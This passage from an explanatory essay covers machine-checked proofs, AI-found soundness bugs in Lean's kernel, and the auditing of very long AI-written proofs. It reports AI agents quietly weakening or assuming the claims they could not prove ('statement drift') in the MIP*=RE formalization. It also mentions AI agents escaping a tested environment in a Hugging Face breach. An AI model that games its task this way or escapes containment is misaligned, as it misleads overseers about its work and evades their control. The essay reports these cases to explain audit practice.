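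For PA itself, given a proof d, Artemov's method works as follows:

1. Find a number n that limits how complex the quantifiers in d are.
2. Take a formula that defines truth for all statements up to complexity n. PA has such a formula for each n, but by a theorem of Alfred Tarski it has none for all statements at once.
3. Show, line by line, that every statement in d is true by this definition.
4. Conclude that d does not end in 0 = 1, which is false by the definition.

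PA can prove that this method always produces a correct proof, but it cannot combine the results into a proof of Con(PA) because more complex proofs require more and more of PA's axioms. By a lemma that Artemov credits to E. Gadsby, if a fixed finite set of axioms were enough for all these proofs, PA would prove Con(PA). Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem and disputes only the usual conclusion that a theory cannot prove its own consistency. He writes that his result removes a "perceived logical barrier" to self-verifying AI.

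A defender of the usual reading can reply that Con(PA) is meant to be about ordinary numbers, and read that way it is true exactly when PA is consistent. Non-standard models affect every general statement in PA. In those models, the formula x + y = y + x also covers the extra elements, yet nobody concludes that it misrepresents the law for ordinary numbers.

Artemov also points out that his definition does not make every true general statement provable just because each instance is, since PA must also prove that the selector always works. This is a real restriction, because PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019.

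More seriously, PA's selector statement about itself has a trivial proof. A different selector, p, checks whether a given x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, p outputs the calculation that shows this. If it does, p extends that proof to a proof of C(x), which is possible because everything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that p always works, and any theory with enough arithmetic and a mechanically checkable list of axioms can prove the same about itself, even if it is inconsistent.

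Artemov describes this selector and excludes it by requiring a convincing informal proof as well as the formal one. He replies that the standard view also needs informal judgement, to prefer Con(PA) to Rosser's consistency statement, which PA proves. The comparison is fair, but needing an informal proof means that a machine check of a selector proof could not show on its own that PA is consistent. The persuasive part is the informal argument that every line of a PA proof is true, and someone who doubts PA's axioms will doubt that argument too.

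The result is also of little help to an AI agent that has to approve a successor. Given a finished proof d, the agent can use Artemov's method to prove that d does not end in 0 = 1, but it could also check this by reading the last line. For any particular text t and statement A, PA proves "if t is a proof of A, then A", so the agent can accept each of its successor's proofs after checking it. Löb's theorem never prevented this. The Löbian obstacle arises when the agent needs one general statement about all the proofs its successor might find, before the successor has found them, and separate statements about individual proofs do not provide one.

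## The 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean's official kernel is a C++ program that its developers review and test, not one of the verified programs described above. A kernel has a soundness bug if it accepts a proof that the rules of its logic don't allow. The worst soundness bugs allow a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. Carneiro wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, in its entire release history, while such bugs in Coq were reported periodically.

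Soundness bugs are rare, and ordinary testing tends to miss them. Carneiro says they usually occur in places the developer didn't think to test. An AI system can search such places at length. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin found proofs of `False` in Rocq with an AI-assisted search. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that the same AI found two bugs in nanoda, the independent Lean kernel written in Rust, and none in the official kernel. By the end of August, people using AI models had found several bugs in the official kernel too.

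### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, which showed that the argument did not depend on the conjecture. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour after his report and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. De Moura explained the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

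The bug concerned definitions of new types. In Lean, a user defines a type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree could be a node together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is "nested" because it uses lists of trees to define a tree. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type and then checks the simpler definition.

Some types also take an argument that isn't used to build their members, like a label attached to a list. The auxiliary type left out this argument, so the kernel never checked it. The argument could be nonsense, such as an expression that treats an object of one type as an object of another. Kumar's file used such an expression to derive a contradiction.

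Lean's front end, which translates source text into the core language, does check these arguments, so the file had to bypass it by running a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, a security advisory, lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the severity as medium.

### Why nanoda accepted it too

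Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which checked the argument that the official kernel skipped but had a different bug. When an expression extracted a component from a composite object, this version did not check that the expression named the object's correct type. The skipped argument in Kumar's file contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted because of this bug. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and its fix came a week before Gopinathan's report.

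People often justify a second checker by multiplying error probabilities, but this works only for bad proofs that arise by chance. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million, and their errors are independent, both accept only one in a trillion. Someone who searches for a bad proof that passes both needs only one bug in each and a way to combine them, however rarely ordinary proofs would trigger either bug.

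The second kernel still made the exploit harder, because the exploit needed two bugs instead of one. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, as long as users keep both kernels up to date. In the passages skybrian quotes, Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

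The bug also affected lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, because Carneiro had ported its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is not really an independent implementation. A finished correctness proof for lean4lean would have had to deal with the missing check.

### The fixes from July to September

The Collatz bug was the second in a series. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first, which Patrick Hulin found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel failed to reject a certain kind of definition when it contained a variable that nothing had introduced. Exploiting this required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

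The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Two are the fixes already released in July, three repair other soundness bugs, and one repairs a possible soundness bug. The other six make the kernel more robust, but none of them blocks a known way to prove `False`.

Three more soundness bugs followed in 4.33.1. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all of them, using the company's internal models.

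| First stable release with the fix | Date in 2026 | Fault | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | The kernel accepted some definitions with variables that nothing introduced | Not reported |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | The kernel skipped an argument in nested definitions | An older version accepted the exploit because of a separate bug |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | Three further soundness bugs | Running nanoda as well protects against the one that gets past Comparator |
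| 4.33.1 | 21 August | The result of an equality test depended on earlier tests | Rejected both known exploits |
| 4.33.1 | 21 August | The kernel sometimes failed to recognise a proposition | Accepted the exploit |
| 4.33.1 | 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Unaffected |

The equality bug is surprising because it didn't require a wrong answer from the kernel's equality test. The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the test never confirms a false equality, but it fails to confirm some true ones. So it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c.

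To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities, it would also confirm the third. The third equality was correct, but the kernel would not have confirmed it if it had tested it before the other two. An OpenAI agent exploited this dependence on order to make the kernel build an induction rule whose statement didn't match the way the rule computed, and derived `False` from the mismatch. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has tested.

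The next bug in the table involved Lean's rule that all proofs of the same proposition are equal. If data such as "true" or "false" could be extracted from proofs, two equal proofs could yield different data, and true would equal false. The kernel prevents this by checking whether something is a proof before allowing data to be extracted from it. In some cases the kernel couldn't evaluate a type far enough to determine whether it was a proposition, and treated it as not being one when it should have rejected the expression.

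The exploit for this bug also passed nanoda, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug. In this case lean4lean, a port of the official kernel, was apparently safer than nanoda, which is more independent of it. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty check, which had to be fixed separately.

The last bug was in the software that manages the kernel's memory, which counts how many places still use each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. A 32-bit counter could overflow, and the kernel might then use memory that had already been freed. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`.

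The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, lists three soundness issues with the same reference numbers as those in 4.33.1. Counting each bug once, the releases from July to September fixed eight soundness bugs and one possible soundness bug. The notes for 4.34.0 also state that the three bugs Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who only check their own ordinary source code.

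### Faults in the logic, the kernel and the surrounding software

All eight were mistakes in software. A proof assistant's logic could also be inconsistent, and then even a perfect kernel would accept proofs of `False`. The first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, which contained itself, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. Adding independent kernels does not help with this kind of fault, because they all correctly implement the same inconsistent rules. The main evidence against such a fault in Lean is Carneiro's proof that its type theory is consistent if a certain extension of set theory is.

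In the Collatz bug, Lean's kernel implemented a good logic incorrectly. Lean's rules do not allow the bad argument in Kumar's file, so another kernel could reject the file by following those rules correctly.

A fault can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, describes one that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a low-level function for extracting part of a string. If a user asks for one byte at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. A proof could use both versions to conclude that the empty string equals a non-empty one, then derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

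Lean's editor showed check marks beside this proof, but the kernel was correct to accept it. The proof was a valid derivation from a false axiom, which recorded the result of the compiled calculation. `#print axioms` lists that axiom beside the three standard ones. Another kernel would also accept the proof if its user permitted the axiom.

A later release can lack a fix that an earlier one contains. Trail of Bits reports that the first release candidate of 4.34.0 contains the patch, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026) dates that candidate to 10 August. The stable version 4.33.1 came out eleven days later and still had the fault.

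### What each defence catches

The defences against these faults overlap only in part.

| Defence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom report | Gaps, extra axioms and reliance on the compiler | Kernel bugs |
| Comparator with the official kernel | Altered statements, forbidden axioms and tampering with a running copy of Lean | Kernel bugs that an exported proof can trigger |
| Independent kernel | Bugs that it doesn't share with the first kernel | Shared bugs, combinations of different bugs, and an inconsistent logic |
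| Re-checking on a newer version | Bugs that developers have fixed since the first check | Bugs that nobody has found |

Comparator gives the kernel only an exported copy of the candidate proof, so programs in the candidate file can't interfere with the process that gives the verdict. Hulin's bug therefore did not affect Comparator. The Collatz bug did, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because the bad definition was part of the exported proof.

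Reservoir's *Comparator* lists the assumptions behind the tool's guarantee. One is that the Lean kernel is correct or, if the user also runs nanoda, that at least one of the two kernels is. For a few days in July, this assumption was false for anyone who used the official kernel with a slightly old nanoda.

Comparator also needs human help when the solver must supply a definition. Suppose the task is to define a proposition P, meant to be either `True` or `False`, and to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to P. A solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so Reservoir requires every such answer to pass an additional check, possibly by a person.

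An exported proof doesn't change, so it is easy to re-check on a newer version. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* keeps the Collatz exploit as a permanent test. The official kernel from version 4.28.0 accepts it, while the repaired official kernel and current versions of nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

The Lean Kernel Arena runs many such tests on competing kernels. Breitner counted five checkers there in February 2026. By 28 November there were 36, including variants of the same program and some written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Fifteen of them, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the collection. Since many of these tests come from known bugs, a perfect score is weaker evidence that a checker has no bugs of kinds nobody has thought of.

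### Kernel bugs and checked impossibility theorems

The bugs give little reason to doubt the halting theorem or Rice's theorem. Both are in Mathlib, which the arena uses as its largest valid test. The official kernel re-checks the whole library in about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda in 16 minutes, and the fastest checker in about one minute. The proofs of Rice's theorem in HOL4, Rocq and PVS do not depend on Lean's code. All these checks could be wrong only if several different programs had bugs that supported the same false theorem, and the short proof that people can follow on paper was wrong too.

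Even the discovery that Lean's logic is inconsistent would not threaten the halting theorem. Boyer and Moore proved it in a much simpler logic.

Spivack's theorem, `no_total_self_certifier`, has far fewer independent checks, but its argument takes only four ordinary steps. Anyone with the source code can rebuild it on a current version of Lean and check it with a second kernel. They can also look for programs that send definitions directly to the kernel, as the Collatz exploit did, because such a simple proof doesn't need them. Checking this way should take minutes, but it would not test the theorem's premises.

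A kernel bug matters more if the proof is too long to read and its author, human or AI, benefits whenever a checker accepts it. Kumar's file shows that two kernels can both accept an AI-assisted proof of a false conclusion. But an author can more easily write a misleading theorem about AI by adding a strong enough hypothesis, as in the earlier theorem `anything`, and no bug fix will make a kernel reject that theorem.

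## Lean proofs too long for people to read

Someone who reads a short proof line by line may notice that a hypothesis is too strong or a definition is wrong. Some AI-written proofs from 2026 are too long to read this way, at hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines. Their readers have to rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof and concentrate on the statement.

Robert Pollack described this division in his 1998 essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. Suppose somebody gives you a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is too long to read. Before you can believe the theorem on this evidence, you need to know whether the file is a derivation in the stated formal system, and whether the statement it derives means the same as Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can check the derivation, but it can't check that the two statements mean the same thing, because one of them is informal.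 Pollack added that even checking the derivation depends on knowledge of the physical world, since you have to trust that a real computer ran the program correctly.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the conjecture, which he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no written proof.

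According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-generated written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The "de Bruijn factor" is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). This proof has no human version to compare, but the Lean code has at most 68 lines for each page of the machine's draft, so Lean's demand for detail is not the main reason that nobody can read the proof.

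The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities said in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" the proof was correct. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their statement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation had run the code through Lean's checker.

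Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", and the communities answered them. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists the questions.

| Buzzard's question | The communities' evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
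| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the export |

Sutherland (2026) logged his checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof occupies about 62 GB. The checker Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland used Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof, but he posted the files and commands so that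 others could repeat the checks without it. The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Sutherland's own run of that check was unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), although the kernel had already accepted every module separately.

Con-leche was a new checker. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he began looking for a more trustworthy checker during that summer's search for kernel bugs. His earlier attempt was too slow because it justified every step of every proof in set theory. Con-leche comes with a single formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Con-ron, another checker that the communities ran on the export, also has one. These proofs also protect against a fault in Lean's logic, which a checker without such a proof could not detect.

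These checks make an error in the proof very unlikely, but mathematicians have only begun to understand it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

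*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. It records separate machine checks of two deductions, each of which assumes a bound on certain sums over primes. These two theorems alone do not prove the Riemann hypothesis. The rest of the library proves the bound, which is most of the difficulty.

### The statement that people had to read

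The statement is short enough to read in a minute. Here is Mathlib's definition as Sutherland gives it, but with the conditions rewritten as a chain of implications:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 →
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number `s`, and `s` is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of `s` is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so `k + 1` makes the list of exceptions begin at −2.

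Most textbook versions omit the condition `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there. If that value were 0, the statement without this condition would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

A reader also has to trust `riemannZeta`, whose definition is longer, but Mathlib contains theorems that show it is the right function. For every s with real part greater than 1, it equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. Someone who accepts these theorems does not have to study its definition.

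In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed this part of Mathlib. They also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, that a sequence with a fixed step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, contains infinitely many primes if its starting number and step have no common factor greater than 1. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have blocked that proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in the library, along with related known theorems, before Alpöge had a proof.

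### Navier–Stokes and the October catalogue

OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 concerned a less settled problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows, and a famous problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. The company said its AI agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

The proof has hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had checked it with their own programs and that it passed. Mathematicians still disagreed about whether it answers the original question. De Moura attributed the distrust mainly to ethical objections to AI companies, but someone without those objections can still doubt that the theorem answers that question.

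The force is one reason opinions can differ. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem permits four answers. Two state that smooth flows continue forever when no force acts, one for unlimited space and one for a periodic setting. The other two state that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no suitable smooth solution exists for all time. A breakdown theorem with a force can therefore count as an answer if the force satisfies Fefferman's conditions, but it would not establish whether a fluid can break down without one. Both sides can accept every line of the proof, so checking it with another kernel would not resolve their disagreement.

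In October, OpenAI released a catalogue of about 720 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Kang and Kim report that the company gave the model roughly four thousand problems. Many of the manuscripts have Lean versions, but the catalogue of formal proofs lists its review status as unchecked. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

One entry claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof confirms this claim, since his theorem excludes all zeros with real part above 1/2. But people would still have to compare the entry's formal statement with the claim to know whether OpenAI's model had proved it too.

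### How a true theorem can miss its target

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's blog post, points out that a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean causes no visible failure. The result is a true theorem about something else. Such mistakes take several forms:

- A definition can be wrong. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a full formalization, without `sorry`, of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis. A member of the Lean forum replied by quoting a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. An equivalence about a placeholder tells us nothing about zeta.
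- The conclusion can be too weak. "There is a number C such that f(n) ≤ C for every n" means that f never exceeds a fixed limit. "For every n there is a number C such that f(n) ≤ C" is true of every function, because C can be f(n).
- Nothing may satisfy the hypotheses, as in the earlier theorem `anything`, and this can be harder to notice than it was there. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. None has exactly six elements, so any theorem that begins "for every field with six elements" is true, whatever its conclusion.
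- A convention can change the meaning. In Lean, x / 0 equals 0. If an author defines a system's error rate as failures divided by tests, a system that nobody has tested has an error rate of 0 and satisfies "the error rate is below 1%".

Conventions are easy to overlook because the formula looks the same as on paper. Here is an example about twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. An author might try to express it as "above every number n there are two different primes at most 2 apart":

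```
theorem close_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, n < p ∧ n < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨p, hnp, hp⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)
  obtain ⟨q, hpq, hq⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (p + 1)
  exact ⟨p, q, by omega, by omega, hp, hq, by omega, by omega⟩
```

The English sentence does express the conjecture. All primes above 2 are odd, so two different ones at most 2 apart must differ by exactly 2. But the proof uses only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. It first obtains a prime p of at least n + 1, then a prime q of at least p + 1. The last line combines these primes, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, proves the remaining inequalities.

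The theorem is so easy because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. They cannot be negative, so Lean defines p − q as 0 whenever q is larger than p. For n = 10, one can take p = 11 and q = 101. They are 90 apart, but Lean evaluates 11 − 101 as 0, which is at most 2.

Replacing `p ≠ q` with `q < p` repairs the statement. Subtraction then has its usual meaning and the statement is equivalent to the twin prime conjecture, but the proof no longer works. It finds primes with `p < q`, and nothing in the proof keeps their difference small if they are swapped.

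A reader could find the original mistake by testing the formula on a pair that should fail, such as 11 and 101, but `#print axioms` would not reveal it and no kernel would reject the proof. The proof's surprising shortness is also a warning, which a reader of a proof with millions of lines would not get.

### Auditing a proof by AI agents

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of mistake arises in a large project and how people can look for it. MIP\* = RE, a theorem of quantum complexity theory, implies that a referee with limited computing power can confirm that a program halts by questioning two far more powerful provers, who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate.

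The proof relies on a test in which the referee checks whether the provers' answers agree with a single polynomial. A gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected several published results, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE. A replacement test repaired that proof. The project formalized the theorem that provers who usually pass the replacement test must answer approximately according to a shared polynomial. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, under human supervision.

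When an agent could not prove a claim, it sometimes changed the claim. Lu and colleagues call this statement drift. These early drafts show three ways in which it happened:

| Part of the proof | Intended claim | Early draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding lemma | There are ideal measurements close to a given one, on the same space | Allowed a trivial measurement on an unrelated one-dimensional space |
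| Laplacian identity | A sum over the edges of a graph equals a matrix expression | Defined the sum as the matrix expression |
| Self-improvement lemma | One can construct a measurement with certain properties | Assumed that such a measurement exists |

The number of `sorry` placeholders was a poor guide to progress. On 29 April only one remained, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 statements on the project's plan were still not fully formalized. The missing work had moved into hypotheses and definitions. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose to ten, and the agents did not close the last one until 23 May.

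The team therefore kept a "blueprint" that linked each claim in the published paper to its formal version, and other agents compared proposed changes with both. It also added automatic checks, one of which flags a hypothesis that repeats the theorem's conclusion, though it catches only obvious repetitions. Of the 21,651 comments and reports from the project's reviews, 55% concerned the mathematics and its agreement with the paper.

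After the proof was complete, an audit confirmed that it used only Lean's standard axioms. An expert who co-wrote the published proof then compared the main formal statements with the paper. The expert and the rest of the team also read the definitions behind those statements, down to Lean's basic notions. Reading the statements alone would not have been enough. In the early draft, for example, the Laplacian identity looked correct even though the sum was defined incorrectly.

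Comparing the Lean text with the paper also revealed mistakes in the paper. The published theorem needed two extra conditions, one of which is that a certain number of samples be greater than zero, and several of its intermediate error bounds were wrong. People therefore could not audit the Lean text just by checking that it matched the paper. They had to decide which was wrong wherever the two differed.

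Thomas Vidick has since completed a formal proof of all of MIP\* = RE on top of this library, which is further evidence that the statement is right. A theorem that is too weak tends to fail when somebody builds on it, as the early rounding lemma did when the next stage needed a real approximation.

In a smaller project, an author can make the same kind of audit easier by reporting which parts a person has read. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, Mayer (2026) used AI agents to find and formalize proofs about compressing text. He states that he checked the main Lean definitions and statements himself. The accompanying files list where the formal statements differ from the printed ones, and the paper explains which results from other authors the formal proofs assume.

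### Claims about AI have no shared definitions

The auditors had something to compare the formal text with. Number theorists agree on what the zeta function is, and theorems in Mathlib determine its values everywhere except at 1. The MIP\* = RE team had a published paper, and one of its authors could explain what each sentence meant. Even in the Navier–Stokes dispute, people can list the competing versions of the problem and say exactly how they differ.

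Researchers have no comparable definition of "aligned". If it means never performing a forbidden action, then a program that does nothing is aligned. An author could also require the program to carry out its users' requests, but would then have to define when an ambiguous request has been fulfilled and what should happen when two users want opposite things. Each choice produces a different theorem. Mathematicians can test a definition of zeta against its known values, but people disagree about which programs a definition of "aligned" should include.

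The phrase "verifies itself" causes a similar problem, because it has four meanings and a theorem that rules out one may not rule out another. Spivack's theorem covers every nontrivial extensional property, so it requires no definition of alignment, and the word "aligned" appears only in his English explanation.

Alpöge proved a statement he had not written. By contrast, the author of a theorem about AI usually writes the definitions, the theorem and the English summary, so a reader who doubts that they match has no standard version to check them against.

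## Proofs that a particular system is safe

Engineers have long used proof assistants to prove the narrow claim that one program meets one specification. For example, a developer doesn't need to define "aligned" to prove that a payment program never spends more than €2,000. Such a proof can be possible even if the property is undecidable over all programs. Some verified programs have been in use for more than a decade, which provides evidence about how well the proofs hold up and where faults still occur.

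### Why one exploit refutes safety and tests don't prove it

Kang and Kim compare the logical form of "a program is unsafe" with that of "a program is safe." Let R(a, w) be a relation between numbers a and w that a program can check in finite time.

- A Σ₁ statement has the form ∃w R(a, w), meaning that some w passes the check.
- A Π₁ statement has the form ∀w R(a, w), meaning that every w passes the check.

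The letters Σ and Π come from an older notation in which a sum meant "some" and a product meant "every". The negation of a Σ₁ statement is a Π₁ statement, because "no w passes" means that every w fails, and a program can also check whether a given w fails.

For a program P, let Viol(P, x, s) mean that P has broken its specification after running on input x for s steps. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. The two statements are:

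- P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s).
- P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s).

An exploit is a particular x and s, and a single run confirms it. A passed test also settles only one pair, but safety requires every pair to be safe. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as input and misbehaves on exactly one value. A billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. Testing every input for long enough would amount to a proof, but at a billion tests a second it would take more than 580 years.

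This analysis applies to rules that forbid something, but not to Pérez-Acle's rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

### An invariant proof for a small payment system

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, which is a property of the program's state that stays true throughout every run. Kang and Kim divide the proof into three parts:

1. The property holds in every starting state.
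2. No step of the program destroys it.
3. It excludes a violation.

For example, suppose that a program books trips and keeps two numbers. `spent` is the money already paid, and `held` is the money reserved for bookings that hotels have not yet charged. Both start at 0. The program can take three kinds of step, each for some amount a:

- Reserve: if spent + held + a is at most 2,000, add a to `held`.
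- Pay: if `held` is at least a, move a from `held` to `spent`.
- Cancel: if `held` is at least a, subtract a from it.

The specification is that `spent` never exceeds 2,000. This property holds at the start, but it fails the second part of the proof. If `spent` is 1,900 and `held` is 500, the property is true, but paying the 500 raises `spent` to 2,400. The program can never reach a state with 1,900 spent and 500 held, but the proof has to show why.

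A stronger property, spent + held ≤ 2,000, can be proved by induction. The sum starts at 0. The system allows money to be reserved only if the new sum is at most 2,000, paying leaves the sum unchanged, and cancelling reduces it or leaves it unchanged. The property therefore holds after any sequence of steps, however long. Since `held` is never negative, `spent` alone can't exceed 2,000 either.

Here is the same argument in Lean:

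```
structure Account where
  spent : Nat
  held : Nat

inductive Step : Account → Account → Prop
  | reserve (s h a : Nat) (ok : s + h + a ≤ 2000) : Step ⟨s, h⟩ ⟨s, h + a⟩
  | pay (s h a : Nat) : Step ⟨s, h + a⟩ ⟨s + a, h⟩
  | cancel (s h a : Nat) : Step ⟨s, h + a⟩ ⟨s, h⟩

inductive Reachable : Account → Prop
  | start : Reachable ⟨0, 0⟩
  | next {x y : Account} (hx : Reachable x) (hs : Step x y) : Reachable y

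theorem within_budget {x : Account} (hx : Reachable x) :
    x.spent + x.held ≤ 2000 := by
  induction hx with
  | start => simp
  | next _ hs ih => cases hs <;> simp only at ih ⊢ <;> omega
```

`Step` lists the permitted steps, and `Reachable` describes the states the program can reach from the start. The proof covers the starting state first and then each kind of step. The arithmetic is routine, and only finding the stronger property takes thought.

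### Four conditions for relying on the proof

According to Kang and Kim, a safety proof in a theory T guarantees that the deployed system is safe only under four conditions:

1. The checker is sound, so it accepts only proofs that follow the rules of T.
2. T is consistent.
3. The specification captures what people mean by "safe".
4. The model fits the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model cannot.

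If T is consistent, any Π₁ statement it proves is true. Consistency is a weaker condition than proving only true statements. Suppose T proves that P is safe, but P has an exploit. Running the exploit is a finite calculation, so T can also prove that the violation occurs. T then proves both a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the second condition remains an assumption. But every proof in T relies on this same assumption, which logicians have long studied, whereas each new program needs its own safety proof.

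The payment program could fail the third condition if `spent` left out booking fees. It could fail the fourth if a hotel charged the customer's card directly, because no step in the model does that. Two copies of the program could also overspend if both read €500 left in the budget and each reserves €500 before the other updates the total. This can't happen in the model, because each step finishes before the next begins. Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth condition with the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which AI agents escaped a tested environment through a channel that allowed more than the testers had assumed.

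The bugs in Lean's kernel violated the first condition, and the audits of long proofs mainly concerned the third. Verified software also tests the fourth, because it runs on real machines.

### The seL4 operating-system kernel

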